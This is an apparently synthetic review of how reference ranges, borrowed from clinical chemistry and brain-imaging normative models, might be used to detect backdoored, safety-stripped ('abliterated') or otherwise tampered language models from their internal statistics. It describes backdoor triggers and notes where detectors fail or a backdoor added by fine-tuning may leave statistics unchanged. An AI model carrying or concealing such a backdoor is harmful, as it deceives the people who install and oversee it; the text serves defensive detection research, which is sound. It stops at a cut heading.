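# Reference ranges for the internal statistics of AI models, and their use in detecting tampered models

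## What would a reference range for a model's internals be?

A reference range is the interval that contains a stated share, usually 95%, of the values measured in a population considered normal. Medical laboratories print one beside a blood result to show whether the value is unusual. Neural networks, the trained programs behind chatbots and image classifiers, also contain measurable quantities, billions of them in a large model. In principle, someone could measure the same quantities in many networks, record the usual ranges, and examine more closely any network whose values fall outside them.

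Such a test would be most useful to people who receive a finished model and cannot see how its maker trained it. Anyone can download an "open-weight" language model, whose developer publishes the trained network itself. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) describes several ways a user could end up with an altered or mislabeled model. An attacker may swap the files in the registry or during the download, a developer may pick up an altered copy by accident, or the label on the download page may be inaccurate. A cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint of a file) can verify a model only when the file should match the original bit for bit, so it no longer works once someone compresses or converts the model for legitimate reasons. Putting test questions to the model is slow, and no list of questions covers everything, so the remaining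 option is to examine the model's internals.

### What there is to measure

A network is a long chain of arithmetic. Its weights are numbers that are set during training and stay fixed afterward. For example, a weight of 0.03 might multiply one neuron's output on its way to the next layer. An activation is a value computed inside the network while it processes an input. The same neuron might have an activation of 2.1 when the input is "The capital of France is" and −0.4 when the input is a cake recipe.

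Most language models are transformers, which pass tokens (words or pieces of words) through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, and a head's attention pattern is the set of weights that determine how much it draws on each earlier token. At the word "is", one head might put a weight of 0.7 on "France" and spread the remaining 0.3 across other tokens. These attention weights change with every input, unlike the trained weights. A feature is a direction in activation space that stands for a recognisable concept, such as France or legal language. Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents each activation as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. An internal statistic is any number computed from the model's weights, activations, attention patterns or features rather than from its answers, such as the average weight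 size in layer 5.

Developers usually start with a base model, trained on large amounts of general text, and train it further to produce a fine-tune, such as a chat assistant. The weight difference is the fine-tune's weights minus the base model's. Developers share some fine-tunes as LoRA adapters, which are small low-rank weight updates that users download separately and add to the base model.

A backdoor, which many sources call a trojan, is hidden behaviour that a secret trigger switches on. For example, a backdoored classifier might grade film reviews correctly, except that it labels any review containing the string "cf" as positive. A clean model is one known or assumed to have no backdoor. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) assumes the defender is in the position described above, with the trained weights but no knowledge of the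 training data or process. It notes that a backdoored model processes ordinary inputs normally, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor.

Researchers usually grade a detector by its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. Computing it requires labelled examples of both kinds, and it measures only how well the detector ranks them. A reference range sets a cutoff using clean models alone, and a high AUC does not provide that cutoff.

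### Four decisions

Building a range for models takes four steps:

1. Choose a statistic.
2. Fix the inputs on which to measure it.
3. Choose a reference population, the set of models from which to compute the range.
4. Set the limits.

Messenger's scanner has cut-offs that are not a reference range in the strict sense, but it shows how much hangs on each step.

The statistic measures how far apart a model's activations are for harmful and harmless requests. The scanner runs pairs of matched prompts, such as one asking how to build an explosive device and one asking how to build a birdhouse, and records the activations at the last token. It draws a line from the average harmless activation to the average harmful one, projects each prompt's activation onto that line, and divides the distance between the two group means by the groups' pooled standard deviation. Safety training tends to push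 the groups several standard deviations apart.

The inputs are only sixteen such pairs per concept. When Messenger resampled the pairs, the 95% confidence intervals had a median width of 3.4 standard deviations. The scanner passes a model above 3.5 and rates it critical below 2.0, so the median interval is more than twice as wide as the gap between the two thresholds. A different sixteen pairs could easily have changed a model's grade.

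The choice of population matters even more. Messenger measured 14 models from four families, including five whose safety training had been removed or weakened. The pass mark is set at 3.5 so that "abliterated" models, whose weights have been edited to delete refusals, will fail. A true norm would be based only on clean models, and here it would be quite different. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, an ordinary release, has a separation of 1.39 and complied with 95% of the harmful test requests. Messenger counts the alarm it sets off as correct, which it is for a buyer worried about harmful answers, but it is a false alarm for a buyer worried about tampering. If the clean population includes Mistral, the lower limit has to fall to about 1.4, and an abliterated Llama model with a separation of 3.33 passes. Excluding Mistral means deciding what counts as normal before measuring anything.

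A 95% reference range excludes one clean model in twenty by design. Estimating its limits also takes many clean models. Only 2.5% of the population lies beyond each limit, so a sample needs forty clean models before even one is expected to fall below the lower limit. Messenger tested its cut-offs on each of its fourteen models after resetting them on the other thirteen, and they classified 10 of the 14 correctly.

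### Normal compared with what?

"Normal" can refer to at least four different populations, and an outlying value means something different in each.

| Reference population | What varies within it | What an outlying value points to |
|---|---|---|
| Many inputs to one model | The text, image or sound | An odd input |
| Many fine-tunes of one base model | The further training | An odd fine-tune |
| Many training runs of one recipe | The seed, the random number that fixes a run's starting weights and data order | An odd run |
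| Many model families | Developer, architecture, size and training data | An odd model, or merely an unfamiliar design |

Anyone who downloads a model can collect activations from it on as many sentences as they have, but each additional fine-tune, training run or model family requires someone to train another model. A model family is a group of models from one developer that share an architecture and training recipe.

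Reference ranges over inputs already exist. *RangeAD* (Hinkamp, Klüttermann and Müller, 2026) builds one for every monitored neuron in a classifier. It runs clean data through the network and records, for each neuron, the interval between a low and a high quantile of its outputs, such as the 1st and 99th percentiles. A new input's score is the number of neurons whose outputs fall outside their intervals. With 1% cut off at each end and 17,664 neurons, as in the paper's image experiment, an ordinary picture should put about 350 neurons out of range, so only an unusually high score matters.

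The method detects odd inputs well, as measured by AUC, the chance that an odd input scores higher than a normal one. On twelve sets of tabular data, even the weakest of three network sizes averaged 0.79, against 0.76 for the best rival. On images, where the odd inputs were astronomy photographs and optical illusions, the 17,664-neuron version reached 0.97 and the best rival 0.68. For gunshots among street sounds, the method scored 0.88 to 0.91, depending on the quantile. However, untrained networks also beat almost all the rivals on the tabular data, so a good part of the signal evidently comes from the data passing through the network and not from anything the network has learned. Hinkamp and colleagues leave language models to future work.

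Mechanistic anomaly detection has the more ambitious aim of noticing when a model reaches its output by an unusual internal route, even if the input looks innocent and the output plausible. A trusted set of inputs, on which the model is known to behave normally, defines the usual route. Keenan and colleagues make small random changes to the model's trained weights and track its loss, a measure of error, on the trusted inputs and the new one. The losses should rise and fall together if the model processes the new input with the same mechanisms as the trusted ones, but not if it uses a backdoor. This is because a backdoor that leaves clean performance intact has to sit in directions of weight space that hardly affect clean inputs. On language models, the method reached AUCs of 0.98 or more across several types of backdoor.

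Results are less consistent when the anomaly is not a planted trigger phrase. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models to answer correctly when a prompt contained one set of names ("Alice" and similar) and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained another ("Bob" and similar). They then fitted detectors to easy Alice-type prompts and tested them on hard prompts of both types. One detector measured how far activations lay from the trusted average, allowing for their usual spread and correlations. Another, much like RangeAD, counted sparse-autoencoder features that had never fired on trusted data. Some detectors did very well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks, and many scores on Llama's non-arithmetic tasks were close to chance. Scores mostly fell when the data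 included more than the original two names, which suggests that the detectors had partly been responding to the names rather than to how the model reached its answer.

All of these methods flag unusual inputs, not tampered models. Suppose a downloaded model has a backdoor, and its new owner runs clean data through it and records a range for every neuron. Those ranges accurately describe the model on clean data and may look normal. The backdoor can set off an alarm only when a triggered input arrives, which helps someone who monitors every input in service but not someone deciding whether to install the model. An alarm also doesn't prove tampering, since a photograph of a nebula would be unusual for a clean classifier too. Judging a model requires a population of models, and all the activations from one network still count as a sample of one. The counterpart of RangeAD at that level would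 be a one-class detector fitted only to clean models.

### The call for norms

Jihoon Jeong, a physician who works in computer science at the South Korean institute DGIST, explicitly advocates population norms for AI models. In *Model Medicine*, Jeong (2026) proposes a clinical discipline for AI and, under the heading "The Absence of Normal", notes that it lacks these norms. Jeong had run 720 language-model agents through a survival simulation and compared the models with one another. The results were comparative data, such as the finding that Mistral is more reactive than Haiku. Normative data would show how many standard deviations Mistral lies above the average for models of its class, a measure called a z-score. Jeong argues that collecting such data requires large samples of models, standardised conditions, and dimensions defined before measurement begins.

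Jeong's proposed dimensions are behavioural: how much a model's output shifts with context, how closely it follows instructions, how much it attends to social matters, and how well it holds up under stress. A separate tool, Neural MRI, measures the model's internals. It computes statistics of each layer's weights, records activations and attention, and lets users browse sparse-autoencoder features. It grades findings from normal to severe, but it has no established ranges to grade against, so Jeong treats a grade as a prompt for human review, not a diagnosis. Its "healthy baseline" is a scan of one model, Google's Gemma-2-2B, on one prompt.

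Jeong's next case shows why a single model can't serve as the standard for others. Gemma spread its activity evenly across its layers, while a Llama model of similar size concentrated nearly all of it in two early blocks. Llama looks diseased by Gemma's standard, and Gemma looks wasteful by Llama's. Jeong therefore compares a model with itself, before and after fine-tuning or under deliberate damage, or with a well-defined population from the same architectural family. In places the paper goes further and defines a disorder partly by deviation from the model's own baseline, "rather than from a population norm". But another of the paper's lists of criteria, adapted from psychiatry, mentions neither a baseline nor a population norm. Its criteria are whether a trait is pervasive, inflexible, impairing and harmful.

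These definitions are hard to reconcile with the call for norms, and the choice between them matters for detecting tampering. Someone who receives a finished model has no earlier state to compare it with, so if the model arrived with a backdoor, the backdoor is part of the baseline. That person needs a population norm, and as of March 2026 Jeong had not established one even for behaviour.

The follow-up papers have not filled the gap. *M-CARE* (2026) sets out a format for case reports on behavioural disorders. *MTI* (Jeong, 2026) profiles ten small models on the four behavioural dimensions, with cut-offs taken from the same ten models. Jeong acknowledges that this is circular and that moving the cut-offs by 0.05 would reclassify two or three models. Using population norms to diagnose disorders is still listed as future work.

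Work outside this programme has come closer to publishing a range for an internal statistic. *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions* (Ding, 2026) takes the absolute values of the weights in each matrix, drops the largest tenth and the smallest tenth, and fits a Weibull curve to the rest. Under that curve, the share of absolute values larger than x is exp(−(x/λ)^k), where λ sets the scale and k the shape. Ding studied the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, in 12 base models from seven families, ranging from 70 million to 14 billion weights. Every model's median k fell between 1.186 and 1.204.

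That band is very tight, partly because the random numbers with which training starts already give a k of about 1.205. Ding finds that training moves the weights a long way but barely changes this statistic, and notes that two matrices with the same distribution of values can compute different things. If pretraining barely changes k, there is little reason to expect that a backdoor would. The limits are also the lowest and highest of twelve values, not a 95% interval, and they apply only to Ding's exact method, which uses the middle 80% of weights. With the middle 90%, none of the twelve models falls inside them. The population also included no chat models, which are what many people download.

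The band also describes whole-model medians, and individual layers can fall outside it even in untampered models. In three of the twelve models, all from Alibaba's Qwen family, some early feed-forward layers fall below it. When Ding extended the check to eleven Qwen models, all seven with 3 billion weights or more showed the same departure. Ding examined one flagged block and traced much of its departure to a group of channels with unusually small weights. Ding's main text reports no test on tampered models.

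## How do medicine and brain imaging decide what counts as normal?

Laboratory medicine took decades to develop the kind of norms that Jeong finds missing for AI models. In *The Role and Limitations of the Reference Interval Within Clinical Chemistry* (2024), Timbrell describes how laboratories before the 1960s worked in isolation. Each derived its own "normal range" from a poorly defined group of patients, so results for a person treated in two regions could be impossible to compare. In 1969, Gräsbeck and Saris proposed measuring properly chosen healthy people instead and using the middle 95% of their values as the range. They called this a "reference interval", another name for a reference range. The older word "normal" had caused confusion because a patient may take it to mean "healthy" and a statistician "bell-shaped".

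The current rules come from guideline EP28 of the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI), which publishes standards for medical testing. The institute reaffirmed the third edition of the guideline, *Defining, Establishing, and Verifying Reference Intervals in the Clinical Laboratory* (Horowitz, 2010), without changes in 2020.

### From healthy people to two limits

To set a reference range, a laboratory first has to find healthy people and judge their health by something other than the test in question, such as medical history, a physical examination or other laboratory results. Deciding whom to include can be hard. Doctors measure the protein cardiac troponin when they suspect a heart attack, but Timbrell points out that sepsis, a blood clot in the lung and extreme exertion also raise it. Including people in those states in the reference population changes the limits of the range.

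Mistakenly including a few sick people in the healthy sample can badly distort the reference limits, because only the most extreme values determine them. *Reference ranges for clinical electrophysiology of vision* (Davis and Hamilton, 2021) gives the example of a disease that weakens the eye's electrical response to light. In a sample of 100 people, the 2.5th percentile is the third-lowest value. If three of the 100 have the disease undiagnosed, the lower limit of normal is a sick person's value. If two have it, the limit drops from the third-lowest healthy value to the lowest healthy value.

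The standard method assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution. The laboratory ranks the values and reads off the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles. Davis and Hamilton give n = 100/P − 1 as the smallest sample that can separate two percentiles P points apart, so telling the 2.5th percentile from the 5th takes 100/2.5 − 1 = 39 people. With only 39, the lowest value becomes the lower limit and the highest becomes the upper, so one person with an extreme value can shift a limit a long way.

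CLSI recommends at least 120 people, mainly so that a laboratory can tell how uncertain its limits are. By convention, each limit gets a 90% confidence interval, which allows a 5% chance of error on either side. Ranked data can bracket the true 2.5th percentile only if at least one person in the sample falls below it. In a sample of n people, the chance that nobody does is 0.975^n, which drops under 5% only when n reaches 119. With 120 people, 114 values fall inside the range and three beyond each limit, and the confidence interval for the lower limit runs from the lowest value to the seventh-lowest.

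Even 120 people are often too few to set a reference range. Davis and Hamilton recommend that the confidence interval around each limit span less than 20% of the reference range. When they drew 120 values from a skewed distribution, the interval around the upper limit spanned 29% of the range. Bootstrapping, which resamples the same data many times, narrowed it only to 23%. According to *An innovative approach based on real-world big data mining*, 120 people are far from enough for substances that vary widely.

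If the values follow a bell curve, a laboratory needs fewer people. It sets the limits at the mean plus and minus 1.96 standard deviations, and the confidence interval of each limit is ±2.81 × s/√n, where s is the standard deviation. The range is 3.92 × s wide, so about 55 people are enough to satisfy the one-fifth rule. But physiological measurements seldom follow a bell curve, and the fit is worst in the tails, where the limits lie. When Davis and Hamilton applied the formula to their skewed sample, the confidence intervals were only 13% as wide as the range, but the one around the lower limit missed the true value. Limits like these miss abnormally low values and flag ordinary high ones. Taking logarithms of the values first sometimes removes the skew.

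Discarding outliers raises a similar difficulty because it narrows the range, so the test catches more disease but also flags more healthy people. One common rule discards any value more than three interquartile ranges (the width of the middle half of the data) beyond the quartiles. It removes two values in a million from a bell curve but two in a thousand from Davis and Hamilton's skewed distribution, even though all of those values are genuine.

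### One range or several

Healthy people also differ systematically. Timbrell notes that Black people tend to have higher vitamin B12 concentrations than other groups, but laboratories have mostly derived their ranges from white populations. Doctors have therefore probably missed B12 deficiency in Black patients. The remedy is a separate range for each subgroup, each based on its own 120 people. Splitting by sex takes 240 people, and splitting each sex into four age bands takes 960.

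*Reference Intervals and Percentiles for Hematologic and Serum Biochemical Values*, a study of captive macaques, uses a numerical rule to decide whether a subgroup needs its own reference range. If the common range fits a subgroup perfectly, 2.5% of its members fall beyond each limit. If the actual share beyond each limit is between 0.9% and 4.1%, the subgroup keeps the common range. Otherwise it gets its own, provided it has enough members.

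Few laboratories can recruit 120 healthy people for every test, so CLSI allows them to borrow a range and check it. *Evaluation of analytical performance of Alinity i system on 31 measurands* describes the check, in which a laboratory measures twenty suitable people and accepts the range if no more than two fall outside it. This check is weak. If 10% of local healthy people fell outside the borrowed range, twice the intended share, a sample of twenty would still pass about two times in three.

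### Comparing people with themselves

A reference range normally uses one sample per person, so it mixes two kinds of variation. Blood sugar, for example, fluctuates around a set point in each person, and that set point differs from person to person. Separating the two kinds of variation takes repeated samples from the same people. Clinical chemists express each as a coefficient of variation, the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean, and write CV_I for variation within a person and CV_G for variation between people.

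The index of individuality is the ratio of within-person variation to between-person variation, CV_I / CV_G. Fuller versions add the instrument's measurement error to the numerator. When the index is below about 0.6, results vary much more between people than within one person, so the population range is a poor guide to whether a result is unusual for a given person. Above about 1.4, the population range works well. Veterinarians now invert the ratio, according to *Current and emerging concepts in biological and analytical variation*, so a high value in their papers corresponds to a low value here.

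Many routine blood tests have a low index. *Evaluation of Biological Variation of Different Clinical Laboratory Analytes in the Blood*, a study of healthy adults in Bangladesh, gives figures that work out to 0.48 for blood sugar, 0.35 for sodium, 0.29 for chloride and 0.27 for phosphate. *Biological variation of immunological blood biomarkers in healthy individuals* reports high values for two signalling proteins of the immune system, interferon-gamma (1.52) and interleukin-8 (1.70), but 1.14 or less for every other marker in the study.

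The Bangladeshi study found that blood sugar had a CV of 5.10% within people and 10.70% between them. If the population mean is 5.0 mmol/L, these combine to a CV of √(5.10² + 10.70²) = 11.9%, or a standard deviation of 0.59 mmol/L. The reference range is then 5.0 ± 1.96 × 0.59, or about 3.8 to 6.2 mmol/L. If a woman whose blood sugar is usually around 4.2 mmol/L then has a result of 6.0, her level has risen by 43%, but the laboratory report would not flag it because 6.0 is within the reference range.

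The reference change value would catch this. It is the size of difference between two results from one person that ordinary fluctuation will exceed only 5% of the time. Both results fluctuate, so their difference has √2 times the spread of a single result. The formula is

1.96 × √2 × √(CV_I² + CV_A²),

where CV_A is the instrument's measurement error. Leaving that error out, the reference change value for blood sugar is 2.77 × 5.10%, or about 14%. The woman's rise is three times as large.

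With a few more past results, a doctor can work out a personal reference range. Coskun (2024), in *Diagnosis Based on Population Data versus Personalized Data*, centres it on the person's own mean and sets the limits at

± k × √((n+1)/n) × √(SD_I² + SD_A²).

Here n is the number of past results, and SD_I and SD_A are the within-person and instrument standard deviations. The multiplier k is 1.96 for long records and larger for short ones. If the woman has five earlier results that average 4.2, k is 2.78 and her personal range is about 3.5 to 4.9, a little over half as wide as the population range. Five results is a realistic number. *Comparative evaluation of methods to determine intra‐individual reference ranges* (Hirabayashi, Tsukada and colleagues, 2020) used five samples from each of 20 healthy people, taken two weeks apart.

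Coskun wants laboratory medicine to move from population ranges to personal ones. But a personal range requires earlier results from a time when the person was well. Coskun acknowledges that an unnoticed illness may shift the range, and suggests still using population data to limit extreme personal ranges.

### Norms that change with age

Separate ranges work well enough for sex but badly for age, because age has no natural dividing lines. Paediatricians have long used growth charts, which show the usual spread of heights at each age. A normative model generalises the growth chart by predicting the normal value and spread of a measurement from covariates, known characteristics such as age that shift the normal value.

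In brain imaging, the usual covariates are age, sex and the scanner. Kia, Huijsdens and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Regression for Multi-Site Normative Modeling of Neuroimaging Data*, define a person's deviation as

z = (y − predicted mean) / predicted spread,

where y is the measurement and both predictions depend on the covariates. Suppose that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, averages 2.6 mm thick in healthy 30-year-old women on a certain scanner and 2.4 mm in 75-year-olds, with a standard deviation of 0.1 mm in both groups. A thickness of 2.4 mm then gives the younger woman a z-score of −2 and the older woman a z-score of 0. Under a bell curve, the 95% range runs from −1.96 to 1.96, so only the younger woman falls outside.

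*Brain charts for the human lifespan* (2022), by Bethlehem, Seidlitz and colleagues, was the largest project of this kind when it appeared. They pooled 123,984 MRI scans from more than 100 studies, covering 101,457 people aged from 115 days after conception to 100 years. They fitted their curves only to healthy controls, separately for each sex, and let both the average and the spread change with age. Cortical grey matter volume peaks at 5.9 years on these curves, deeper grey matter at 14.4 and white matter at 28.7. Earlier reports, from smaller samples with narrower age ranges, had put the cortical peak two to three years sooner. *White matter micro- and macrostructure brain charts for the human lifespan* has since added more detailed charts of white matter.

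Bethlehem and colleagues then gave each scan a centile, its rank among healthy people of the same age and sex. A person's centile stayed stable across repeat scans. In two twin studies, centiles were also more heritable than raw volumes, by 11.8 percentage points on average, which suggests that the adjustment removes noise while preserving biological differences. Among the diagnoses they compared, people with Alzheimer's disease differed most from healthy people. The median woman with the disease was at the 14th centile for grey matter.

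In *Evidence for embracing normative modeling*, Rutherford, Barkema and colleagues tested whether deviation scores are more useful than the raw measurements. They used models fitted to about 58,000 people for brain structure and 22,000 for connectivity, meaning how closely the activity of different brain networks rises and falls together. They applied the models to two studies of schizophrenia and one of healthy young adults.

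| Task | Measurement | Deviation scores | Raw data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the measures that differ between people with schizophrenia and controls | Structure | 117 of 187 | 0 of 187 |
| | Connectivity | 50 of 136 | 0 of 136 |
| Tell people with schizophrenia from controls (AUC) | Structure | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| | Connectivity | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Predict cognitive ability (squared error, lower is better) | Structure | 0.699 | 0.708 |
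| | Connectivity | 0.877 | 0.890 |

The gains in the group comparisons and in the structural classifier are statistically significant, and the other three are not. The size of the larger gains is surprising, because Rutherford and colleagues had already regressed age, sex and scanning site out of the raw data. They were puzzled at first to find no group differences in the raw data, since other researchers had reported some. The data did show a similar pattern, but it was too weak to survive correction for multiple tests. Perhaps the effect of age can be estimated far better from tens of thousands of people than from the roughly 200 in the schizophrenia studies. But part of the contrast comes from a very poor baseline, whose AUC of 0.43 is slightly worse than guessing.

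The figure of 0.87 also depends on diagnostic labels. Rutherford and colleagues used a reference population to compute the deviation scores, but to get from scores to diagnoses they trained a classifier on people already labelled as patients or controls.

### Correcting for the scanner

Measurements of cortical thickness vary between scanners far more than measurements of height vary between tape measures. Kia and colleagues fitted one normative model to 7,499 scans from 33 scanners without accounting for which scanner was used. A simple classifier could then identify the scanner from the model's z-scores with 71% accuracy, so a patient's apparent deviation from normal was partly due to the scanner.

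They compared three corrections:

- **ComBat**, a method borrowed from genomics, estimates each scanner's offset and spread and removes them from the data. It protects only the effects that the researcher thought to list in advance, and it needs the data from all scanners at once, so a new hospital can't simply join later.
- **A separate model for each scanner** avoids both problems, but a scanner with few scans gets a shaky model.
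- **Hierarchical Bayesian regression** also gives each scanner its own parameters but assumes that they all come from one common distribution. A scanner with little data then borrows strength from the rest.

After correction with any of the three methods, the classifier identified the scanner no better than chance. The hierarchical method predicted data from held-out healthy people better than ComBat did, but hardly better than separate models. Its main advantage is that it can apply its estimates from old scanners to a new one. The new site then needs only some local controls, meaning healthy people scanned at that site, to recalibrate it.

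Alyas, Horsley and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Modelling in Neuroimaging*, used epilepsy data to try to find out how many local controls a normative model needs. They had 23 patients and about 70 controls from one scanner. For each sample size from 10 to 69 controls, they calibrated an existing model on 1,000 random draws and estimated how much one brain region differed between patients and controls. They then compared these estimates with the 95% confidence interval from a large earlier study. Fewer than 30% of the estimates fell inside the interval with ten controls, and half did with thirty.

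Alyas and colleagues decline to set a universal minimum but report reliable results with at least 30 controls. Even so, 30 controls give a fairly rough estimate of the site's standard deviation. By their figures, the estimate has a 98% chance of being within 30% of the true value, and a 30% error could turn a true z-score of 2 into anything from 1.5 to 2.9. Bethlehem and colleagues, who are more cautious, found that more than 100 scans from a new study were enough for stable centiles. They do not claim reliable results for smaller studies or for a single patient's scan.

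Using controls from the same scanner as the patients matters much more than using controls who match the patients in age or sex. When Alyas and colleagues calibrated a normative model for patients under 40 using controls aged 40 and over, the pattern of differences across brain regions still correlated at 0.84 with the pattern from age-matched controls. With mostly male controls for mostly female patients, the correlation was 0.94. With 30 controls from a different scanner and scanning protocol, it was −0.09, essentially no relation. The model already accounts for age and sex using data from thousands of people, but the offset of a new scanner can only be estimated from local controls.

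If calibration has worked, the local controls' z-scores should average 0 with a standard deviation of 1 and show no trend with age. Alyas and colleagues also advise recalibrating on random resamples of the controls to see whether the patients' scores stay about the same.

### Unusual is not the same as diseased

Even advocates of normative modelling warn against interpreting a large deviation as illness. Rutherford and colleagues use "normative" in a strictly statistical sense and note that an unusual brain measurement may be a healthy adaptation. *A Bayesian Longitudinal Spatial Normative Model For Individualized Brain Deviation Mapping* (Korley, 2026) describes people whose brains deviated markedly in several regions while their overall cognitive scores were preserved.

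The opposite error, missing people who are ill, is at least as serious. A group can differ clearly from the norm while most of its members fall within the normal range. The median woman with Alzheimer's disease was at the 14th centile for grey matter, which was the largest difference from healthy controls in the comparison. Yet at least half of these patients were at or above that centile, well inside the 95% range.

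Laboratory medicine distinguishes two kinds of limit. A reference limit is based on healthy people and determines how often a test flags them. A decision limit is the point at which doctors diagnose or treat, and Coskun stresses that setting one requires data from patients. For example, the American Diabetes Association diagnoses diabetes at or above a fasting blood sugar of 126 mg/dL (7.0 mmol/L), well above the upper reference limit.

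Another problem in psychiatry and neurology is that patients with the same diagnosis often deviate in different places. Korley and Alyas et al. both treat this as a reason to use normative models, since a group average can hide what is unusual about each patient. That is a good reason, but the variation also means that there may be no single deviation to look for, and that a doctor can't easily infer the disease from a deviation.

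The same difficulty arises with EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. In *Normative Deviation Modeling for EEG-based Depression Detection* (2026), Jiang, Cheng and colleagues fit their reference models only to healthy people, but acknowledge that deviations from a healthy pattern do not necessarily help to detect depression. To make a diagnosis, they feed the deviations and other EEG features into a classifier trained on labelled patients.

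Kia and colleagues had more success using the norm alone. They calibrated their model on healthy people from new scanners and used the size of each person's deviation as the test score. In at least some regions of the cortex, this score separated patients from healthy people better than chance for every diagnosis they tried except attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. This is encouraging for research, but a usable test would have to do much better than chance. Bethlehem and colleagues do not claim to diagnose individuals. *Neuroimaging brain growth charts*, a commentary on their work, agrees that the charts suit research better than the clinic for now, citing the shortage of repeated scans and the difficulty of combining datasets.

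### The conditions medicine relies on

Population norms work in medicine when doctors can tell who is healthy without using the measurement itself. The norms require at least 120 healthy people for each subgroup, or a much larger sample for a model that adjusts for differences between subgroups. A new patient has to resemble these people in every respect that shifts the measurement, unless the model allows for the difference. If the instrument changes, someone has to measure healthy people on the new one.

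A reference range can detect an illness only if the illness changes the measurement by more than healthy people differ from one another. If the change is smaller, an earlier result from the same patient, taken when they were well, is usually more informative than a larger reference population. A diagnosis also needs evidence from people who have the disease, because a range built only on healthy people can show that a result is rare but not what caused it.

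## Do internal statistics keep similar values across model families and sizes?

Several groups have measured internal statistics on dozens or hundreds of published models, usually to predict accuracy or to make models more efficient. Their measurements also show how much ordinary models differ. Tampering would have to move a statistic beyond this normal variation for a reference range to detect it. Some weight statistics differ little between models, but the largest activation varies more than 5,000-fold among models of similar size.

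### The power-law exponent of weight matrices

A weight matrix W stretches its inputs more in some directions than in others. The eigenvalues λ of WᵀW are the squares of these stretching factors. In a trained network most of them are small and a few are very large. Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, described the upper part of this distribution with a power law:

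density of eigenvalues at λ ∝ λ^(−α), for λ between λ_min and λ_max.

If α is 2, doubling λ makes the density four times lower. If α is 4, it makes it sixteen times lower. A low exponent therefore means that a few directions dominate. When k eigenvalues λ_i lie above λ_min, the usual estimate is

α = 1 + k / Σ ln(λ_i / λ_min).

Multiplying the whole matrix by a constant leaves α unchanged, which is an advantage over measures of weight size. In a simple network, someone can multiply one layer by ten and divide the next by ten without changing any output. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026) point out in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* that this kind of rescaling can push size-based measures to any value.

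Martin and colleagues used their tool WeightWatcher to compute the exponent α in a collection of at least 500 image models and about 100 language models. They expected α to be between 2 and 4 in well-trained networks and treated values far above 6 as a warning. People now associate the tool with a healthy range of 2 to 6, and read lower values as overfitting and higher ones as too little training.

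OpenAI's original GPT and GPT2-small have the same architecture but different exponents. OpenAI trained the original GPT on a deficient dataset, and some of its layers have exponents as high as 12. It trained GPT2-small on more and better data, and every layer has an exponent of 6 or below. The average exponents for three larger GPT-2 models are close together, at 3.82, 3.97 and 3.81.

Image models are less uniform. In the VGG series, α rises from about 2 to 5 through the convolutional layers. In the deepest ResNet it stays near 2 through almost all the layers, and in DenseNet some layers reach 8. All of these models are accurate and widely used. Martin and colleagues advise caution when comparing very different architectures. Their summary of how well such metrics predict accuracy covers only 108 of more than 400 models, partly because they excluded architectures where the relationship was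 reversed.

Later tests cast doubt on the idea of a healthy range. *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (2022) tested whether the eigenvalues follow a power law. Among the dense layers of the large pretrained networks it examined, only one layer of AlexNet passed. When the eigenvalues don't follow a power law, the value of the fitted exponent depends heavily on how the analyst did the fitting.

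Mason-Williams and colleagues tested the 2 to 6 range for the exponent α. They trained 100 small networks to read handwritten digits, then reset one layer at a time to its values from before training. Resetting the third, fourth or fifth layer lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points, yet many of the exponents fell far outside the range. They also replaced single layers of four larger pretrained models with random numbers. The rank correlation between the new exponent and the model's performance was between −0.13 and 0.01. Finally, they trained networks while keeping α within a chosen range. Networks with α between 18 and 20 reached 90% accuracy, about the same as those with α between 2 and 6.

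According to Mason-Williams and colleagues, ordinary models fall inside the range partly because of the usual starting weights and partly because of the training algorithm. They found that a network's exponent after training correlates with its exponent before training, and that in networks whose exponent starts above 6, it falls toward the range during training.

This undermines α as a measure of quality, but a statistic can have a reference range without measuring quality. Cholesterol would still have a normal range if it had nothing to do with heart disease. The experiments do change how to interpret an outlier, because a model with an exponent of 15 may simply come from a developer who chose unusual starting weights.

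Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), including Mahoney, still support the theory. In *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, they derive a related measure from the final layer alone. At its best setting, the measure depends on the ratio between the arithmetic and geometric means of the eigenvalues, so it is lowest when the eigenvalues are all equal. It tracks accuracy well within each of three groups: the Pythia models, the Qwen3.5 models and a set of image classifiers. The derivation assumes that the models being compared learned from the same dataset, and Wilson and colleagues describe the earlier successes of α as holding within groups of models. Neither the theory's supporters nor its critics offer a single scale for comparing all models, so they are closer on this point than their papers' titles suggest.

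In the largest recent survey, *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Prasad and colleagues (2026) computed exponents for up to 499 language models. They always fit the top half of the eigenvalues, while WeightWatcher picks the λ_min that gives the best fit, so limits from one method do not apply to the other. Zhang and colleagues also associate larger exponents with over-trained layers, whereas Martin and colleagues associate them with under-trained ones.

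To compare two models, Zhang and colleagues rank the layers by exponent, separately for each type of matrix, and correlate the rankings. The correlation is 0.97 or more between Llama-2-7B and its fine-tunes, compared with 0.60 to 0.92 between unrelated models of similar size. Using this similarity alone, the method traced 126 of 128 fine-tuned or otherwise derived models to the correct one of eight base models. Pretraining evidently sets most of the pattern, and post-training hardly changes it. The method therefore works well for identifying a model's origin but is less promising for detecting tampering, because an attacker who adds a backdoor by fine-tuning may change the pattern just as little.

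### Differences within a model's weights

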